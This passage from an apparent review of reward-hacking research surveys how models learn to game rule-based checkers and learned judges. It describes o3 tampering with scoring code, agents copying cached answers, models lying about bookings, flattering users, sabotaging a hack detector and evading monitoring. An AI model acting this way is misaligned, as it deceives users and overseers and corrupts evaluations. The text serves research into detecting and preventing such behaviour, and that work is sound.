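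Wrong rejections can still increase the incentive to use an existing trick. Suppose an agent succeeds honestly in 40% of its attempts and knows a trick that the scorer accepts 30% of the time. If the scorer accepts 56% of real successes, as the web rules did, honest work earns the reward in about 22% of attempts, less often than the trick. If it accepts 83%, as the GPT-4o judge did, the figure rises to about 33%, and honest work earns the reward more often. A judge that accepts more real successes therefore reduces the incentive to hack, provided that it doesn't also accept new tricks.

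How a developer combines a rule-based checker with a learned judge affects how much reward a model can get by fooling the judge. In the two-stage check for mathematics, a "{" that fooled the judge earned as much as a correct answer. In the coding reward, a failing fix that fooled the judge completely could earn at most as much as a passing fix that the judge scored at zero. The coding agent could still gain by impressing the judge when none of its attempts passed the tests.

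## Studies of human approvers judging before and after the outcome

A person who approves an agent's work can make the same serious mistake as a lenient checker and accept work that is wrong. People often have only minutes to decide, and they usually rate the work before anyone knows how it turned out. Showing them the outcome first can prevent some of these mistakes, but it can also give the agent a reason to fake the outcome.

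### Approval under a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how well people judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on human approval. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, both now several generations old. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

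For the questions, 35 experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes to judge whether an answer was right. For the programs, 10 computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Nobody told the judges whether an output came from before or after training.

For the questions, the training reward came from a learned approval model. One version was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. For the programs, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train such a model. People in a pilot had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated this with a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

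| Training reward | Change in approval, in points | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Learned from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance after training. Lack of effort does not explain their errors, because the judges used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs after it.

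After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that a judge wrote. The written rule produced the largest rise in approval, so a hand-specified reward that copies people's shortcuts can also train a model to exploit them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

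### Whether the training could reward the truth

In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether this training was ordinary. They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, to 482. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The approval models received the question, the options and the argument but no passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

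Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version, but gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model, and prompted it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the hacking disappeared. They then went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model and prompt. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but it cannot be the only cause of the original hacking.

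For their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the original study's three set-ups and did not repeat its tests with people. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that many companies also shorten their training texts. The team withheld the passage from the approval model because people with little time cannot check a long document either.

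The measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers after training, but the critique narrows the conclusion. The question-answering models learned to persuade in a set-up where they could seldom find the right answer and the approval model could not recognise it. This fits the earlier finding that policies exploited learned judges on hard problems but not on easy ones.

### Ratings from users

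Companies can also train models on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users. In four settings, they repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a 2024 chatbot model, on the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

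| Setting | What raised the user's rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful plan | To encourage the plan |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | To report a booking that did not exist, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
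| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The starting model rarely did any of this except in the advice setting and, to some degree, the political one. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

In the personal-problem setting, Williams and colleagues then had most users reward good advice and 2% reward harmful support. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored the same as before training.

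The attempted remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Another remedy used a second language model to remove, before each round of training, any conversations it classified as harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

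Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for these simulated users, so the study cannot show how many real people would reward such behaviour. It shows that a small minority may be enough for the model to learn it, if the model can identify them. Using paid raters reduces this risk because the model usually knows nothing about who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

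### Foresight value and hindsight value

In the booking setting, users gave a high rating because they did not yet know that they had no ticket. A natural remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, which avoids waiting for real consequences by showing the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

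They define a person's *utility* as the total benefit from what happens after the conversation, with later benefits discounted. The two values below differ in whose beliefs about the world they use to estimate it:

- foresight value = expected utility, given what the person believes after the conversation
- hindsight value = expected utility, given what a separate *world model* predicts.

A world model is any model that predicts what will happen, and here it is a language model. The conversation can affect both values by changing what the person decides to do, but only the foresight value also rises when the conversation makes the person too optimistic about that decision.

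Suppose a walker needs waterproof boots and a shop has none. Waterproof boots would be worth 1 to the walker, leaky boots −1, and buying nothing 0. An honest assistant says that no pair is waterproof, and the walker leaves with nothing. A dishonest assistant recommends a pair, and the walker buys it, 90% sure that it will keep water out.

| | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0 | 0 |
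| False answer | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 |

A rating given in the shop rewards the lie, and a rating given after the first wet walk rewards honesty.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a rater who sees enough of the future will give nearly the same feedback as one who sees all of it. If the rater sees N steps and γ is the discount, the part that the rater misses can change the comparison between two policies by at most

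γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is about 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. A single step's reward is at most 1, so ten steps of hindsight guarantee very little if large losses can come later. The proof also assumes that raters correctly value what they see, apart from random error, so it does not cover outcomes that only look good.

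### Results with simulated and human raters

Liang and colleagues tested the method on assistants that advise shoppers, restaurant customers and people choosing online courses. In the shopping task, the assistant sees the price and eight features of each of three products. A simulated shopper has to ask about the features, then buys one product or none. The world model shows whether the purchase meets the shopper's requirement. A simulated rater compares two such interactions, and in the ordinary version does so without learning the outcome.

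Both kinds of training used 10,000 comparisons per task. The assistants had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model served as both rater and world model. This is one of the cleaner tests of the effect of when the rater judges, because the two versions differ mainly in what the rater knows.

The real benefit to the shopper is −1 if the product fails the requirement and 0 if the shopper buys nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,500 and the shopper pays $1,800, the benefit is 0.83. The table gives averages for the smaller assistant, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO trains against a reward model, while Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on the comparisons directly.

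| Training | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Shoppers advised by the assistants trained on immediate ratings were very satisfied but would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight ratings made the average benefit positive but small. It worked almost as well when a much weaker model predicted the outcomes, which matters because a developer may not have an accurate simulator.

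In a separate study, 200 people tried two versions of the 8-billion-parameter assistant in ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and gave a rating. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
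|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, so training on those ratings would have done little to favor the better one. After they learned the outcome, their ratings differed by more than a point. However, these people only evaluated the finished assistants. Simulated raters supplied all the training feedback, so the study does not show how well people's hindsight ratings would work in training.

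The effect also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, an assistant trained with hindsight on the shopping task averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that reward hacking makes language models indifferent to the truth, which leads to flattery, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. Hindsight could discourage misleading true statements too, since a shopper who buys the wrong product loses out even if the assistant said nothing false.

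### When a good outcome misleads the approver

Farquhar and colleagues respond to this work in the MONA paper. They accept that hindsight can address flattery, a single-step hack, but they are concerned with multi-step hacking. They expect that, for future systems more capable than people, it will be safer to keep foresight approval and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as tools that help people evaluate difficult work.

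Car repair is an everyday example of their concern. Suppose a car's engine warning light is on, and an agent that runs a garage can repair the fault for $400 or disconnect the sensor for $20. Without the repair, the engine has a one in four chance of failing within a year, which would cost $4,000. The owner sees only the dashboard and the bill.

| When the owner gives the rating | Cost so far: repair | Average cost so far: disconnected sensor |
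|---|---|---|
| After a week | $400 | About $20 |
| After a year | $400 | $1,020 |

After a week, the light is off either way, so the owner prefers the cheaper job and the agent learns to disconnect sensors. If the agent had asked first, most owners would have refused, even without knowing the chance of engine failure. Foresight approval works here because the action is obviously wrong even though its result looks fine. In the boots example, the problem was obvious only from the result.

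Hindsight is therefore better when the outcome shown to the rater settles whether the work was good, and the agent can improve that outcome only by doing better work. Foresight is better when the approver can judge the action without relying on the agent's description of it, and either the visible outcome is easy to fake or the harm comes later. If the garage calls its plan "clearing the fault" and the owner rates the work after a week, neither kind of approval protects the owner.

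Williams and colleagues simulated users in one setting where a later rating would help and another where it causes the problem. In the booking setting, a later rating would expose the assistant's lie, because the user would eventually find out that there was no ticket. In the advice setting, the user tries something harmful, enjoys it and rates the assistant more highly before any lasting damage appears. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, but it shows how ratings given after the user acts can still reward bad advice if they come before the harm appears.

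Liang and colleagues argue that an assistant has no reason to distort the simulated outcomes, because those outcomes don't depend on what it said about the products. The world model can leave out the conversation because the assistant only talks and the shopper does the buying. This separation is much harder when the agent takes the actions itself. A simulator has to include what the garage did to predict what happens to the car, and one that showed only the dashboard and the bill would lead to the garage being rewarded for disconnecting the sensor.

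Each side's experiments mostly leave out the problem that the other side raises. In the shopping task, the revealed outcome is always accurate and nobody can tamper with it. In the MONA loan task, where using a frozen model's results brought the hack back, the stored decisions were biased, so a better outcome score meant worse work. A fairer comparison would use one task in which the agent can both mislead the rater about its plan and fake the result. The disagreement matters little in practice for a chatbot that gives single answers, because MONA adds no protection there and hindsight can help.

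### Tired approvers

Both kinds of approval depend on the approver paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that people become less attentive as they supervise agents. An agent may ask for permission many times during one task, and people start to approve its requests without reading them carefully. The more reliable the agent seems, the less practice they get at noticing and correcting its mistakes.

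Fatigue also changes what training rewards. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks and earns approval only for those, but could also claim success on the other 40%. These false claims would raise its approval rate to 64% with an alert approver who believes 10% of them, and to 80% with a tired approver who believes half. Fatigue therefore makes the reward for lying five times as large, though the agent is no more capable.

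Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop based on this effect. If developers train agents on tired people's approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. People would then be even less likely to check carefully, and the agents could exploit their judgment to earn reward.

The paper is a position paper and reports no experiments. The studies it cites provide evidence that people accept automated suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and that developers who supervise coding agents often assume code is correct if it passes the tests. Some of the evidence on fatigue is self-reported. Mitchell and colleagues support the feedback loop only by argument and call it "potential". They cite no training run in which approvers grew tired and the agent adapted to exploit them.

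The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports part of the argument, since training a model on an imitation of limited human checking made its errors harder for people to catch. But the judges worked at least as hard after the model was trained as before, so this happened without any increase in fatigue, and rest breaks alone would probably not prevent it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to test whether approval is still reliable. A developer can plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the approver catches, or check whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. A developer could also measure whether the agent's style becomes more confident as its approvers tire, which would directly test the feedback loop.

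One proposed remedy for fatigue is to let an agent finish a logical unit of work and then review the whole batch. This conflicts with the small steps that Farquhar and colleagues recommend. Reviewing every step of 100 tasks with 50 steps each takes 5,000 decisions, while reviewing in batches of ten steps takes 500. But each batch then counts as a single step, so MONA cannot prevent a hack carried out within one batch. A learned approval model can make all 5,000 decisions without fatigue affecting its judgments, but if tired people supplied its training examples, it will learn to make their mistakes.

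## What has been observed in released models and working training systems

Companies train the models they release on many signals at once and rarely publish the details, so when a released model misbehaves, outsiders usually have to infer which signal it learned to exploit. Sometimes the developer explains part of the cause, or outsiders can tell from the exploit what kind of score the model was gaming.

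### Users' ratings and the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

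The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI does not identify that signal. It lists some factors in its rewards, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, but does not say how it measures or weights them.

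The weights in a combined reward can determine which reply training favors. Suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the flattering reply gets the higher reward when users' ratings have more than about 44% of the weight.

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
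|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Flattery becomes the better strategy once the weight passes about 44%, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of them tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who liked it. Such trials usually measure, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. A trial that relies on the same kind of rating as the reward is unlikely to show that a model has learned to exploit that rating.

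In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users rate a reply before acting on it, as in the simulated-user experiments by Williams and colleagues. A shorter optimisation horizon would not have prevented flattery within a single reply, but ratings collected after users had acted on the advice might have helped where it turned out badly.

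The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is the clearest public case of a released model exploiting learned approval, but OpenAI calls its explanation of the flattery an early assessment. The company has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical update that left out user ratings, so nobody outside it can tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

### Models that attack the scoring code

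The best-documented cases of released models gaming written rules come from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer. o3's program found and returned the answer the scorer had already calculated. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish. In another case, o3 redefined the equality test so that every comparison with the correct answer counted as a match.

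An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or in about 30% of runs. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have given it the idea of cheating and made cheating easier. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software that ran the agent was different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

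The model often seemed to know that its behaviour was unwanted. When METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. The model still planned a hack in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real research.

METR points out that the scores on its tests were not training rewards, so o3 probably learned to cheat during training, where similar behaviour was rewarded. METR thinks its tasks resemble training on automatic scores more than training on human ratings, which makes a hand-specified reward the more likely source. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not said which training tasks led o3 to cheat. METR also expects an equivalent problem with learned judges.

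These rates are probably too low because some hacks go undetected. METR looked for hacks in a set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. Together the two methods found five hacks, but the first missed two of them and the second missed one. Both methods may have missed others.

METR advises developers to fix the scoring code when a monitor finds a hack, instead of penalising the model. A penalty could teach the model to hide the hack from the monitor, as happened with the tampering detector in the apple-collecting room.

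*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a much larger incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Keeping the scorer out of reach protects it only if the barrier holds against agents skilled at breaking into systems.

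### What learning to game tests does to other behaviour

In November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, examined whether this habit stays confined to coding. The researchers used coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew a model could cheat on. They told a model about the cheats, either in documents it trained on or in its instructions, and then trained it on the tasks with reinforcement learning. One cheat made the program exit with a code that signals success before the tests could fail.

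The model exploited a hand-specified signal, since automatic tests decided whether its code passed. After it learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on evaluations unrelated to this reward. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. It also reasoned about pretending to share its developers' goals.

Anthropic then trained the model on human preferences, using ordinary chat prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests, but the bad behaviour persisted in some agent tasks, so testing only conversations would have missed it. Learned approval had therefore corrected the behaviour mainly in situations like those in the training.

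As a different remedy, the researchers added an instruction during training that told the model cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. This suggests that the damage depends both on the reward earned and on whether the model learns to treat cheating as a violation. The study did not include a matching run in which a model fooled a learned judge, so it cannot show whether hacking a written rule has worse side effects than hacking learned approval.

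The tasks came from a working training system, but the model was not a released product, and the researchers had told it how to cheat. The result shows what can happen after a model learns these hacks, but gives little evidence of how often models learn them in ordinary training.

### Why DeepSeek trained on rules

Some developers have avoided learned rewards because of reward hacking. In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it used no neural reward models to train R1-Zero, an earlier version trained on reasoning. It had found that such models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them would have required more computing power and complicated the process. DeepSeek instead compared final answers in mathematics with stored ones, ran tests on code, and checked that the model used the required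 format.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek kept written rules for reasoning and added learned reward models for general requests. The paper's September 2025 revision describes a final stage of 1,700 training steps, with preference rewards used only in the last 400. DeepSeek had found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. Its December 2025 report on V3.2 describes written rules for reasoning and agent tasks, and for general tasks a language-model judge with a separate rubric for each prompt.

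DeepSeek's explanation is valuable because it comes from a team that trained a leading model and had to choose its training signal. But the paper does not compare R1-Zero with an otherwise identical model trained on a learned reward. DeepSeek's choice was also partly based on the resources needed to keep a reward model up to date, so it does not only reflect a judgement about which signal is harder to hack.

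Other developers have also seen reward hacking with hand-written reward rules. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training with programmed rewards on a few GPUs, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Agents that read the answer key

Hacking can also occur without any change to a model's parameters. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE*, reports on several months of running systems that improve the written instructions for AI agents. The agents reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and assessed code. One language model rewrote the instructions, another usually judged the results, and the system kept changes that raised the score.

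In some early runs, the agents could open files left over from previous evaluations. They listed the folder, found the cached results and copied the expected answer for the current case. These runs scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. With the old files removed and the agent's tools switched off, the score was 68.1% (32 of 47). Across six sets of cases, runs that used the cached answers always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

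Wahi treats 68.1% as the agent's true ability. Switching off the tools could have made some honest work harder, so the gap may slightly overstate the effect of copying. The copying is certain, because one agent's recorded reasoning included a plan to output the stored answer.

A mistake in the test set exposed the exploit. One case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal contract violation. No sensible reader would do this, so the agent could score at most 46 out of 47 without cheating, and a perfect score meant that something had leaked. Wahi now deliberately adds impossible cases.

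The language model judging these answers compared each one with a stored expectation. The copied answers matched, so the model made no mistake in accepting them, and a rule-based checker would have accepted them too. Two other failures in the same project exploited different parts of the scoring.

| What raised the score | Change in the score | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Using the judge's preferred terms in every explanation | Explanations accepted: 23.1% → 80.0% | The agent found defects no more precisely |
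| Replacing the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder | Average error: 0.96 → 0.92 | The judge stopped giving usable ratings |

The preferred terms misled a learned judge, while the placeholder exploited ordinary code in the scoring program. When the judge's output became unreadable, the program gave every item a default rating of 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's original scores.

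Wahi's remedy is to let mechanical checks overrule the judge, and over about 50 rounds these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. They offer less protection when the stored answers are wrong. In one case, a data error labelled bad contracts as acceptable, and the system deleted correct tax rules from the agent's instructions to match those labels.

### Cheating rates in current models

The security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of current models in December 2026. Its test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others that Faisal reports.

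| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this ranking mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained by uncertainty of that size.

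Gray Swan also counts behavior that doesn't involve attacking a scorer. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it filed no report. The agent completed the task in a way its users would not want, but this didn't depend on a mistake by a unit test or trained judge.

Other tests give very different rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) reports results for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so cheating accounted for 37.1% of the passes. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The 37.1% is a share of successful attempts, while the 0.3% is a share of all logs. NIST (2025) cautions that its figures show what its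 detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model.

Instructions can also change the cheating rate. Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and, in the strictest version, listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, a much larger effect than METR saw with o3. But four models cheated more under the strictest instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system.

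Better tests can make counts of reward hacking more reliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds known loopholes to a set of programming and command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. No person or language model has to recognise the hack, but the method only counts hacks that use the planted loopholes.

### Why a rate cannot be credited to one signal

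Gray Swan's table alone can't show whether written rules or learned approval produce more honest agents, because developers rarely disclose the mixture of rewards they used to train their models. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is unusually open, but it omits the weight given to each reward.

The models also differ in size, training data, safety training and the quality of their tests. One developer may have repaired more loopholes, while another may have trained its models to refuse shortcuts. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing the developer does little to predict the result. A model can also learn about cheats from documents before any reward reinforces them, as in the Anthropic study.

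The comparisons of checkers and judges in smaller models come much closer to isolating the signal than any public ranking does.

### Reports from ordinary use

Tests can also make cheating look more or less common than it is in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Around 2% of the sessions (roughly 170) included severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success, and a similar share included severe cases of agents evading monitoring. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. This resembles tampering with an approval signal, although it is not possible to tell from the sessions whether the agents learned to do it from a reward for approval.

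Larger collections of reports are harder to interpret. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and uses a language model to sort them, labeling 9.1% as sycophancy, 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as test tampering. These percentages cannot show that learned approval causes more trouble than written tests, because the complaints are unverified, nobody knows how many uses produced no complaint, and people may notice flattery more easily than an altered test.

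Anecdotal reports can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the researchers who worked with them, mostly told by those researchers. It largely leaves out staged tests of bad behaviour and focuses on surprises that arose during other work. The cases include exploits as well as useful discoveries such as AlphaGo's Move 37. Because they were chosen for being surprising, the collection can't show how common such behaviour is. Experimenters can, however, try to reproduce the hacks under each kind of training signal while holding everything else constant.
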